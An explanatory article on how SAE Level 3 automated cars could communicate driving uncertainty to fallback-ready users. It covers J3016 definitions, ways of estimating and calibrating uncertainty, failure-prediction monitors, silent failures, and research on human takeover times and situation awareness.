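# Communicating automated driving uncertainty to fallback-ready users in SAE Level 3 vehicles: why it matters for safety

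## The role of the fallback-ready user at Level 3

A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, such as on a motorway in fair weather, while the person in the driver's seat does something else. When a failed part or a change in the road or weather prevents the system from continuing, it alerts this person, called the fallback-ready user, who must then drive. Communicating uncertainty means telling the user, before any such alert, how confident the system is that it can handle the current traffic situation and how likely it is to reach its limits. The hope is that this notice will help users take over more safely.

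The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, first issued J3016 in 2014 and wrote the 2021 edition with ISO, the international standards body. A newer edition, dated 20 September 2026, rewords the one-line summary of each level. The Level 3 summary is now "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and the Level 4 summary is "human driving not needed to mitigate risk". SAE cautions that these summaries are not the definitions, but they put the boundary between person and machine in the same place as the more detailed 2021 definitions.

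### How SAE divides the driving task

The 2021 edition starts from the "dynamic driving task", meaning everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a car in traffic. SAE International lists six subtasks:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching the surroundings, which includes recognising objects and events and preparing to respond to them
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
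- making the car noticeable, with lights, horn or signals

Choosing the destination, the route or the time of departure lies outside the task.

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. The term applies only to Levels 3, 4 and 5. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify at any level because it acts only momentarily. At Levels 3 and 4, the system has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. One of SAE's examples is a feature that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

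SAE separates the fallback from the driving task. When a failure stops the system from driving reliably, or the car leaves its operational design domain, someone or something must perform the fallback by continuing to drive or bringing the car to a stable stop. Level 3 is the category for systems that can do the ordinary driving but may be unable to perform the fallback. SAE gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that drives without help until it reaches a crash scene it cannot get around.

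Two questions are enough to tell Levels 2, 3 and 4 apart: who watches the road, and who is the fallback?

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed? | The system | The system | The system |
| Who watches the road? | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who is the fallback? | The driver | The fallback-ready user | The system |
| Role of the person in the driver's seat | Driver | Fallback-ready user | Passenger |

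At Level 2, the person behind the wheel is still the driver, even if the car steers and brakes for an hour without help. They must watch both the road and the feature, and step in immediately when something goes wrong. The same duty applies at Level 1, where SAE gives the example of a steering feature whose camera fails and which switches itself off at the same moment it displays the fault.

In SAE's matching example for Level 3, by contrast, a radar sensor fails, and the system alerts the user and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds so that the user can resume driving in an orderly way. Those extra seconds make it reasonable to let the user look away from the road.

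At Level 4, nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. Božović (2026) uses Waymo's cars as the everyday example in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. A privately owned car could also have a Level 4 motorway feature, and the person in the driver's seat would be a passenger while it was active. The system might invite that passenger to drive as the motorway ended, but if they ignored the invitation, it would have to bring the car to a stable stop by itself.

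SAE levels apply to features, so "Level 3 car" is shorthand for a car whose Level 3 feature is active; the same car may offer Level 2 on other roads. The levels also describe the roles that the system's design assigns to people, whether or not they perform them. SAE International points out that a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. By the same reasoning, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the designated fallback, and the system keeps driving as if someone were available to take over.

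### Receptive without watching

Under the 2021 definition, a fallback-ready user must be qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and must be "receptive" to system alerts and to evident vehicle failures. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, repeats this wording as the current consensus (DDT is short for dynamic driving task).

A fallback-ready user at Level 3 must be "receptive", which SAE International defines as being able to "reliably and appropriately focus his/her attention in response to a stimulus". SAE distinguishes this from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm. People who hear the alarm and leave the building are receptive to it, even if they were not watching it. Noticing an alert from a Level 3 system is also receptivity, and SAE says explicitly that it does not count as monitoring the system's performance.

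The duty to notice evident failures is easier to overlook because it applies even when the system gives no alert. If a front tyre bursts in stop-and-go traffic, SAE expects the user to feel the car pulling hard to one side and to steer for the shoulder. SAE does not expect the user to notice if the glass falls out of the left wing mirror on an open highway, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect how the system drives.

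A fallback-ready user may ignore the road entirely, as long as an alert or a lurch of the car would bring their attention back to it. Their duty is to respond to such cues, so they can't be expected to act without one. Whether people can keep up this role over a long drive is disputed. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider criticisms of J3016.

### Takeover requests and minimal risk manoeuvres

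The alert is a "request to intervene" in SAE International's terms, a "transition demand" in United Nations vehicle rules, and a "takeover request" in much of the research. SAE defines it as an alert that the fallback-ready user should promptly perform the fallback. This usually means driving, but if the car is no longer fit to drive, it means stopping somewhere sensible.

A Level 3 system must issue a request to intervene in good time when it detects a relevant failure in itself or determines that the car is about to leave the operational design domain. It must then be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds". SAE does not specify an exact duration and leaves time limits to the law.

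If the user does not respond, the remaining option is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car slows down and stops without the user's help. The 2021 edition has no entry for that term and splits the idea between two others. A "minimal risk condition" is the stable, stopped state that a person or a system may bring the car to when the trip cannot or should not continue. A "failure mitigation strategy" is a vehicle function, separate from the automated driving system, that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path after the user has failed for a prolonged time to answer a request.

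Some Level 3 features can do more than stop in their path. They may be able to pull over, but only when there is a clear shoulder next to the lane. SAE does not classify these features as Level 4, because they are not guaranteed to succeed in all circumstances.

A stop in a live traffic lane is a poor result in any case. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) concluded that a system has failed if it cannot get an otherwise working vehicle to a suitable place. Human drivers also stop in the lane, for instance after a heart attack, but the Center replies that nobody can design humans to do otherwise. Engineers can design automated systems to cope with such events. In a Level 3 car, the minimal risk manoeuvre is therefore a last resort, and much of the safety depends on the user taking over well.

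### One trip on a motorway

A hypothetical trip shows the order of events. A motorway is the natural setting, and ISO now has a standard for "motorway chauffeur systems", the first part of which is *Intelligent transport systems* (2026).

At 17:10 a commuter joins the motorway on a dry evening, driving by hand. The car is inside its operational design domain, so the system is available, and she switches it on. From that moment she is the fallback-ready user. She starts a video on the centre screen. (Which cars offer this, and where the law permits it, is a separate matter.)

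At 17:25 it begins to rain. Two minutes later the car is behind a row of lorries, and their spray hides the lane markings from its cameras for a second or two at a time. The system fills the gaps using a digital map, its other sensors and the path of the vehicle in front. In a similar example from SAE International, the system compensates for a short stretch of worn lane markings, the markings return, and then they disappear for longer and the system issues a request. A brief change like this does not necessarily count as leaving the operational design domain. The system must determine when conditions are bad enough to need the fallback. The edge of the domain is therefore seldom a fixed point that the commuter could have looked up before she set off.

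At 17:33 the spray is too thick. A chime sounds, the video stops, and a message tells her to take the wheel.

When heavy rain triggers a takeover request, a user who takes over has a few seconds to work out where the lorries around her are and what they are about to do. She has not seen them before, so she starts with almost none of what psychologists call situation awareness. If she has dozed off or reacts slowly, the car switches on its hazard lights, slows and stops, on the shoulder if it can and otherwise in its lane, where drivers behind will see it late. The rain makes both taking over and stopping more dangerous. Other requests can come in perfect weather with plenty of notice. For example, a system with a map can announce the end of a motorway early enough for the user to finish the scene she is watching on screen.

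Between 17:27 and 17:33, the system was still driving acceptably, but on weaker evidence than before. A Level 3 system monitors its own performance, so it may already have had some measure of the decline. The commuter had no such information, because her dashboard showed the same symbol as at 17:10. She would have felt a burst tyre through the seat, but she could not feel the camera repeatedly losing the lane markings. She had done all that SAE asks of her, since there had been no request to intervene and no evident failure to respond to.

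Whether the car should have told her during those six minutes that its uncertainty was increasing is a separate question from whether she would then have taken over more safely. Users might like such a signal without taking over any better. The signal might also improve takeovers only by getting people to watch the road again, which Level 3 was meant to relieve them of doing.

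## What it means for the driving system to be uncertain

During the six minutes of spray, the commuter's car could have computed several different numbers, any of which might pass for "uncertainty". One is the probability that a faint white streak ahead is a lane marking. Another is the chance that she will have to drive within the next half minute. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, offer a definition for Level 3 cars. Uncertainty represents the automation's "reliability or confidence in mastering the current driving situation", and so it also implies how likely the system is to fail or reach a design limit. (Read literally, the first half defines certainty; uncertainty is the lack of it.)

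Confidence in this sense is a number that software computes from sensor data. Researchers can run user experiments without computing it, for instance by using expert ratings of a filmed drive, as Gerber and colleagues did, or by thickening the fog in a simulator. A car on the road would have to compute it, so it matters what the number measures and how accurate it can be.

Gerber and colleagues also link levels of uncertainty, such as low, medium and high, to the likelihood of a takeover request. At a high level, a request is likely "provided the situation escalates further". Their definition thus combines a judgement about the present with a forecast, and uncertainty can be high without a takeover request following.

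### Four quantities behind one word

At least four quantities go by the name of uncertainty, or get mixed up with it:

- confidence in a single perception or prediction, such as "this is a pedestrian" or "that car will turn left"
- confidence in handling the whole situation
- the chance of a takeover request within the next *h* seconds
- the distance to a known boundary of the operational design domain

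Perception software assigns confidence scores to individual objects and their likely movements. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) deals with the predicted paths of other vehicles, which become less certain the further ahead they reach. One of its drawings shows such a path as a cone. Many confidence scores have no bearing on safety. For example, a system may be unable to tell a van from a small lorry and still keep a safe gap to it.

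The system's confidence in the whole situation, which is the quantity in Gerber and colleagues' definition, depends on what the car has to do next. Doubt about the position of a lane marking matters little on an empty straight road but a great deal when the car is between two lorries.

The probability of a takeover request is a forecast over a time window. It can be written as P(request between *t* and *t* + *h*), where *t* is now and *h* is the length of the window. The probability can only stay the same or grow as *h* gets longer, so "a request is 20 per cent likely" means little unless the window is also given.

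The distance to a known boundary comes from a map. The NDS Association, which publishes a map standard for cars, describes a server that evaluates infrastructure information and vehicle fleet data to mark roads or lanes as allowed or prohibited for a given automation feature. A car with such a map can calculate its distance to the first prohibited stretch. *Precautionary Planning of Minimal Risk Maneuvers* (European Patent Office, 2023), a patent application, describes a planner that checks the road before the boundary for shoulders and emergency bays once this distance falls below a set value, in case the car has to stop there.

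### Cases in which the quantities disagree

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h is 2 kilometres from the end of the motorway, which it will reach in 72 seconds. The chance of a takeover request is close to zero within 10 seconds and close to one within 90 seconds. Nothing about the traffic is unclear, and the system is driving as well as it ever does. The user needs to know that the motorway is ending, but a display that turned red for "uncertain" would give them the wrong reason for the coming takeover.

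Suppose a torn tarpaulin is flapping on the far side of the crash barrier. The object classifier assigns 30 per cent to "animal", 25 per cent to "person" and the rest to other classes. Confidence in this one classification is very low, but the lane is clear and the barrier is solid, so the car can carry on as before.

In the worst case, none of the sensors registers a lorry standing in the lane. The software then has no entry for the lorry to which it could attach a low confidence score, so it reports a free lane with high confidence and plans to drive straight on.

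| Situation | Confidence in perceptions | Confidence in the whole situation | Request within 10 seconds | Known boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway ends in 2 km | High | High | Very unlikely | 2 km ahead |
| Unidentified object behind the barrier | Low for that object | High | Unlikely | Far away |
| Undetected lorry in the lane | High | High, wrongly | Unlikely | Far away |
| Spray hides the lane markings | Falling | Falling | Increasingly likely | None on the map |

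The entries for the undetected lorry would be the same for an empty motorway, except for the word "wrongly", which only an outside observer could add. In the spray, by contrast, all the computed values move in the same direction, so a single uncertainty signal would describe the situation fairly well.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, traces failures to ambiguous or damaged input, to a badly designed or insufficiently trained model, and to kinds of data the system never trained on. Ambiguous input is noise in the data, and statisticians call the resulting uncertainty "aleatoric". For example, spray on a camera can leave too little information in the image to locate the lane marking, however well the network is trained. The other causes are gaps in the model's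 knowledge, which produce "epistemic" uncertainty. A network that has never processed an image of an overturned caravan may misjudge one even in perfect light, but training it on such images would help.

The difference shows up when several separately trained networks process the same scene. Let five of them estimate the probability that the lane ahead is blocked, and let *p̄* be the average of their answers. The total uncertainty, measured as the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, splits into two parts:

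*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* across the networks

The first term on the right is the uncertainty within each network, which mostly reflects noise. The second is the disagreement between networks, which mostly reflects gaps. In heavy spray, all five networks might output 0.5, giving a total of 0.25, all from the first term. For the overturned caravan, they might output 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95. The average and total are still 0.5 and 0.25, but disagreement now accounts for 0.162 of the total and uncertainty within the networks for only 0.088.

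For the undetected lorry, all five might answer 0.02. The total is about 0.02, and neither part gives any sign of trouble.

A car might respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. Slowing down or waiting for the spray to clear can reduce noise, but a gap in training remains until the manufacturer updates the software. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) adds the driving environment as a further source, because darkness or a wet road can make a model less reliable even when its own scores do not reflect this.

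### Estimating uncertainty from disagreement

The five networks above form an ensemble. Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting points, run every copy on each new scene and measure how much their answers differ. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs a single network repeatedly while switching off random parts of it.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested both on planners, which are neural networks that turn sensor data into a path for the car. They used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and counted a "collision" whenever the planned path came within 1 metre of another road user in the next three seconds. No car crashed, but these "collisions" made up 7 to 8 per cent of the moments in the test.

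Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad moment gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dropout reached 0.64 on a planner called UniAD. The best version of an ensemble of five retrained planners reached 0.82 on UniAD and 0.70 on another planner, VAD. This version used a hand-written rule to check each member's output for overlapping paths. In a simulator with only dangerous scenarios, dropout fell to 0.50.

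The dropout score measures how much the planned path varies from run to run. It can be low when the runs all produce a path that leads into another car, and high when they split between two safe paths. The score is useful evidence about the model's knowledge, but a user display would need a measure more closely tied to danger.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another method compares each new scene with the training data. Engineers record the internal features that the network produces for its training images and fit a statistical distribution to those features. On the road, software computes how improbable the current features are under that distribution. If they are very improbable, the software classifies the scene as unfamiliar, or "out of distribution".

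*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), whose test case is an aircraft finding a runway, describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error. A model may cope well with a scene unlike any in its training data, and it may fail on an ordinary one. The flapping tarpaulin would probably set off a detector of unfamiliar scenes, but the undetected lorry might not.

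In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) compared ways of detecting failures in LaneSegNet, a network that maps the surrounding lanes from camera images. They defined a failure as an average error of more than half a metre in the lanes matched to real ones. The best score based on the unfamiliarity of LaneSegNet's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.73. A small network trained on the same kind of features to recognise failures reached 0.78. A third monitor reached 0.83 using only the finished map, checking such things as the length and smoothness of the lanes and whether any lane appeared twice.

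Advani and colleagues found the same pattern with the planner VAD, where they counted a planned path as a failure if it was off by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor using VAD's internal features scored 0.87, while one using the car's motion, the route command and the planned path scored 0.92. That comparison is a little circular, since the error is itself a property of the planned path. They therefore repeated it for failures such as passing too close to other road users or touching the edge of the road, and internal features again added no clear benefit. A carmaker could apparently build a useful monitor for a supplier's software without access to its internal features.

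Even a monitor with a fairly good AUROC misses many errors. When the 20 per cent of lane maps that the output-based monitor rated riskiest were discarded, about 33 per cent of the remaining maps still counted as failures. Discarding 40 per cent reduced this to 23 per cent.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

Engineers can define some limits in advance, such as those on rainfall or visibility, and a monitor can then measure each condition and compare it with the permitted range. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks driving between freight hubs as its example, says that when a vehicle leaves its domain, the system must classify the current conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside the permitted ones, and respond with a minimal risk manoeuvre. The later steps depend on the first, so a car that classifies heavy rain as moderate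 rain will keep driving with no sign of a problem.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance estimate how likely the object detector in a self-parking car is to work correctly. They class rain as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour and put fog in its most severe class when visibility drops below 60 metres. A separate limit for each condition is too crude, because fog that is harmless at walking pace may be dangerous at 50 km/h, so they fit a decision tree to simulated runs to find limits on combinations of lighting, fog, sun angle, speed and rain. They feed the conditions, along with measures of the data and the model, into a Bayesian network, which links variables by probabilities. The network produces the estimate and a variance that shows how certain it is.

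*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a related method that learns readable rules about the conditions in which an object detector works reliably. Such rules are attractive for a user display because "heavy rain" is easier to act on than a bare number. However, hit rates on real roads are hard to find for monitors that use these rules, and the monitors don't cover conditions that nobody thought to list.

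### Learning from past failures

The most direct approach is to collect failures and train a model to recognise what comes before them. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) made an early attempt in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. They compared the output of a camera-based driving model with what human drivers had done in the same place, treated the discrepancy as a failure score, and trained a second model to predict that score. They suspected that failures cluster in heavy traffic, at complex junctions and in bad weather or light, and that a car could therefore warn its driver early.

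In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) trained two models to predict failures, using disengagements recorded during 14 hours of automated driving by BMW test cars. A disengagement occurs when an automatic safety measure or the test driver switches off the automation. One model used camera images and the other used the car's motion, and the researchers averaged the two failure probabilities. The image model identified generally difficult places, such as crowded junctions, several seconds ahead, while the motion model responded to sudden braking or swerving just before the failure. The combined prediction was more than 85 per cent accurate seven seconds in advance, with a false positive rate of 20 per cent.

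Kuhn later added the car's planned paths as a third input. Average accuracy was 79 per cent with motion data alone, 80 per cent with planned paths, 85 per cent with images and 89 per cent with all three. When predicting seven seconds ahead, the combined version detected more than 86 per cent of failures and raised a false alarm in fewer than 15 per cent of uneventful cases. Specific errors are harder to predict early than difficult situations such as a junction, which can be recognised from a distance. In separate work on image labelling, where a network assigns each pixel to a class such as "road" or "person", Kuhn could predict specific errors only up to half a second ahead.

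Xiong and colleagues' own monitor, RiskMonitor, belongs to this family. It is a small network added to a finished planner. Its stronger version combines the planner's internal data with the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. This version reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on all four planners tested, well above the ensembles. When Xiong and colleagues let its alarms trigger the brakes in the simulator, the collision rate of UniAD fell from 64 to 24 per cent. The estimate clearly contained information that a car can use, but the simulator was full of emergencies, so the test hardly penalised needless braking.

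### Lead times, hit rates and false alarms

The same monitor performed worse on recorded everyday driving. With one false alarm every two minutes, it caught between 34 and 54 per cent of the conflict episodes, depending on the planner. To catch 71 to 84 per cent, it had to raise a false alarm every 30 seconds. The test set holds only 50 minutes of driving, which is too short to test a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

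*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more data, covering 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people, with 1,793 takeovers. The cars had Level 2 assistance, mostly openpilot, an open-source system that owners can add to ordinary cars. The researchers trained models to predict whether the driver would take over within three seconds. Limited to one false alarm an hour, the best model predicted 28 per cent of takeovers, largely by detecting the driver's first movements on the pedals and steering wheel. When the researchers withheld those signals and ended the data at least a second before the driver acted, the share of takeovers predicted fell to at most 2 per cent.

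| Work | What the model predicts | How far ahead | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | Disengagement of a test car | 7 seconds | Over 85% accuracy | 20% of uneventful cases |
| Kuhn | Disengagement of a test car | 7 seconds | Over 86% caught | Under 15% of uneventful cases |
| Xiong and colleagues | Planned path within 1 metre of a road user | Up to 3 seconds | 34–54% caught | One every 2 minutes |
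| Xiong and colleagues | Planned path within 1 metre of a road user | Up to 3 seconds | 71–84% caught | One every 30 seconds |
| Wang and colleagues | Level 2 takeover, driver's movements included | Up to 3 seconds | 28% caught | One an hour |
| Wang and colleagues | Level 2 takeover, before the driver moves | Up to 3 seconds | 2% caught at most | One an hour |

Much of the reason the BMW results look far better than the rest is how the researchers count. Suppose a Level 3 car ran a check every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and one of those checks came just before a takeover request. At a false positive rate of 15 per cent, the other 359 checks would produce about 54 false alarms. The monitor would probably catch the one real request, but only about one alarm in 64 would be correct.

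The figures from Wang and colleagues are pessimistic in a different way. Drivers started 92.5 per cent of the takeovers in their data, and people take over for many reasons unrelated to system difficulty. A Level 3 request comes from software that applies set thresholds to the system's measurements, so it ought to be easier to forecast than a driver's decision to take over, at least where conditions worsen gradually. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have published comparable figures for Level 3 requests.

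The driving model in one product, openpilot, already outputs the probability of its own disengagement over five time windows. On the few routes where Wang and colleagues could recover these values, they had an average precision of 0.29, which measures the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds. Guessing would have scored 0.12, and a model that the researchers trained on vehicle data, including the driver's movements, scored 0.77.

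### When 20 per cent should mean 20 per cent

Ranking moments from safe to risky is enough to trigger an alarm. A display that shows a level or a percentage has to meet a further standard, which statisticians call calibration. A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. Of 100 moments that the system rates 20 per cent likely to end in a takeover request, about 20 should do so. (Trust calibration is a different matter, since it concerns the user's beliefs about the system.)

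A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of moments, *pᵢ* is the forecast probability for moment *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if a request followed within the time window and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. If 20 of the 100 moments end in a request, each of those 20 contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and each of the other 80 contributes (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the score, which is the average, is 0.16. If 50 end in a request, the forecast was far too low and the score rises to 0.34.

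If a group of moments share the forecast *p* and a fraction *f* of them end in a request, the score equals (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The first term, the calibration error, is zero in the first example and 0.09 in the second. In a small sample, *p* and *f* are unlikely to match exactly even when the forecast is right. With 100 independent moments and a true rate of 20 per cent, anything from 12 to 28 requests would be unsurprising.

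Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A better system might rate 50 of the same 100 moments at 36 per cent and the other 50 at 4 per cent. If 18 requests follow in the first group and 2 in the second, both systems are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.134 instead of 0.16) because it separates risky moments from safe ones. A system that always displayed the long-run average would also be calibrated, but the commuter could not tell from it when a request was more likely.

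Rare events cause two further problems. First, if only one moment in 1,000 comes before a request, a system that always forecasts zero gets an excellent Brier score of 0.001. Second, engineers often give failures extra weight in training, because a network learns little about failures from only a few examples, and this inflates the probabilities. Suppose a monitor was trained on equal numbers of failures and uneventful stretches and now outputs 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. On a road where one stretch in 360 comes before a request, the correct odds are 4 to 359, or about 1 per cent. Developers can correct for this after training, as Advani and colleagues do for their lane monitors. Without this correction, a display could show 80 per cent dozens of times for each request.

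The outcome that developers use for *o* also matters. Suppose they count only takeover requests. If the system misses a lorry and issues no request, the forecast "no request" counts as correct even though the car hits the lorry. A measure that fits the definition by Gerber and colleagues would have to count failures as well as requests, and failures without a request are the hardest to record.

### Silent failures

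A silent failure is a system error that occurs without a takeover request or warning. Interface researchers have begun to treat silent failures as a separate problem, as in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026). A burst tyre is different because SAE expects a Level 3 user to feel it and respond.

Such errors can come to light in test drives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) separates "passive" disengagements, in which the car detects a fault or a dangerous situation and hands over control, from "active" ones, in which the car detects nothing and the test driver steps in. An active disengagement may be a silent failure that the test driver caught in time. Test drivers have to watch the road, but the user of a Level 3 car may be watching a video and miss the same failure.

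A failure predictor trained on recordings of active disengagements may recognise errors that the driving software did not detect. However, the method can recognise and predict only the kinds of situations that test cars have encountered before, according to the Technical University of Munich's account of the BMW project (TUM, 2021). Each critical moment on a test drive adds an example, and sharing recordings across a fleet widens the range of situations covered, but the predictor still cannot warn of the first case of a new kind.

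Some events happen too suddenly to forecast, even if the system detects them perfectly. When a deer jumps over the barrier or a car swerves across two lanes, the system's uncertainty was correctly low a second earlier, so no gradual signal could have prepared the user.

Errors that every part of the system shares are even harder to detect. If all five networks in an ensemble learned from the same images, they may all miss the same lorry. A monitor that relies on the planner's list of objects can also miss whatever the planner missed. Xiong and colleagues found that 11 to 21 per cent of the conflicts in their data involved an object that the planner had not detected. In one simulated crash, UniAD missed a bus directly in front of the car, and the monitor that used only the planner's internal data underestimated the risk and raised no alarm.

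That monitor still ranked most conflicts with undetected objects above normal driving, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, so the planner's internal data evidently contained some information about the danger. But with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 10 per cent of safe moments, the monitor caught fewer conflicts with undetected objects than with detected ones on all four planners. It caught few of the conflicts with undetected objects on UniAD, which passes only the objects it tracks to its later stages.

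## What a user needs in order to take over safely

Even a perfect forecast of takeover requests would help little if the user could not use the extra time. How they could use it depends on what a takeover requires of them.

Fallback readiness is the ability to get from a non-driving activity to safe, controlled driving in the time the situation allows. Receptivity in SAE's sense is part of it, because a user who does not notice the chime will not take over at all. But a user who hears the chime still has several seconds of work to do before driving well. Readiness depends as much on the road as on the person. The commuter watching her video may be ready to take over if the motorway ends in a minute, but not if there is a crashed car five seconds ahead.

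### The steps of a takeover

Researchers divide a takeover in slightly different ways. A fairly full version has seven steps, shown here for the commuter at 17:33, when the spray gets too thick:

1. Notice: she hears the chime and recognises it as a demand to drive.
2. Leave the other activity: she turns away from the video, puts down her coffee and sits up.
3. Look: she checks the road ahead and the mirrors.
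4. Understand: she works out that the lorry in front is slowing and that a car is coming up in the next lane.
5. Decide: she chooses to brake gently and stay in her lane.
6. Act: she presses the pedal and takes the wheel.
7. Stabilise: she settles into a steady speed, lane position and gap.

The steps overlap, and people do some of them in a different order. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, timed the visible steps on a test track in Sweden. Thirty-three Volvo employees sat in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver in the back controlled it. After a takeover request, they first glanced at the display within 0.8 seconds on average, had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds and looked at the road ahead after about 3. After 4.4 to 5 seconds, they switched off the automation by holding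 down two buttons. One woman took longer because she had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. Two others missed the buttons or let go of them too soon.

Steps 4 and 5 are harder to time because no camera can record when someone understands a traffic situation. The last step can take a long time. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) cites a 2014 simulator study in which drivers resumed control 10 to 15 seconds after the automation switched off and needed up to 40 seconds to drive stably again. Part of the delay arose because the automation switched off unpredictably.

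### Situation awareness

In steps 3 and 4, the user rebuilds what the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness. Her 1995 theory divides it into three levels. The first is perceiving what is there, such as a lorry ahead and a car in the mirror. The second is understanding what it means, such as that the car is faster, so the gap in the next lane is closing. The third is predicting what will happen next, such as that the lorry will brake before the car has passed, which rules out a lane change.

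Each level builds on the one below, so a person who has been watching a video lacks all three. The third is probably the slowest to recover. One glance at a mirror shows where a car is, but judging how fast it is approaching takes a longer look or a second one. Psychologists call a driver who is disengaged in this way "out of the loop", and *When Context Dominates* (2026) links this to lower awareness and slower responses when the driver has to resume control.

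An experiment by the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden shows how little a person absorbed in another task may notice. In DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), 49 people read or answered e-mails while riding round a test circuit in a real car, which a safety driver secretly steered with a joystick. When the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning, nobody took over both safely and in time. Six people intervened a little late, with the car already partly across the line, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. Their heart rhythms changed little, apparently because most did not recognise the danger. When the car clearly asked them to take over, people had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average.

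A user who is aware of the situation may still have too much to do at once to take over well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 simulated takeovers by 57 drivers, who had seven seconds to avoid a crash scene ahead. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but spare capacity, meaning the driver's capability minus the demands of the task, was a better predictor of takeover quality. These are statistical predictions based partly on the drivers' own ratings after each takeover, so they do not establish causes. The takeover request also came only 30 to 60 seconds into each drive, so drivers had less time to lose awareness of the road than they would on an ordinary commute.

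Other researchers use eye measurements to assess awareness. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to predict reaction time from pupil size and the lengths of eye movements and fixations in the five seconds before a takeover. Such measurements may indicate how alert a user is, but an alert user can still be unaware of a car in the next lane.

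### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, covering 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It measures the time from the request, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

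The longest of these takeover times came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers did not hurry. Drivers given more notice generally took control 1.35 seconds later than those given less. Takeover time therefore reflects how hurried drivers are as well as how fast they can act.

An average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to The Irish Times in *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. The drivers were under no time pressure, so the slowest might have been faster in an emergency. Even so, the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to consider the whole range of times, because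 a period that suits the average driver is too short for many others.

Real users may be slower than participants in experiments. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages leave out people who never reacted. Most of the experiments tested each person more than once, and participants were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. The owner of a Level 3 car might go for weeks without a takeover request.

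*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that the recommended notice before a takeover ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies it compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to make a deliberate input, and the recommended notice left them another 6 seconds. Most of the notice is therefore for what happens after the first reaction. Hua and colleagues conclude that no single takeover time is safe in every situation.

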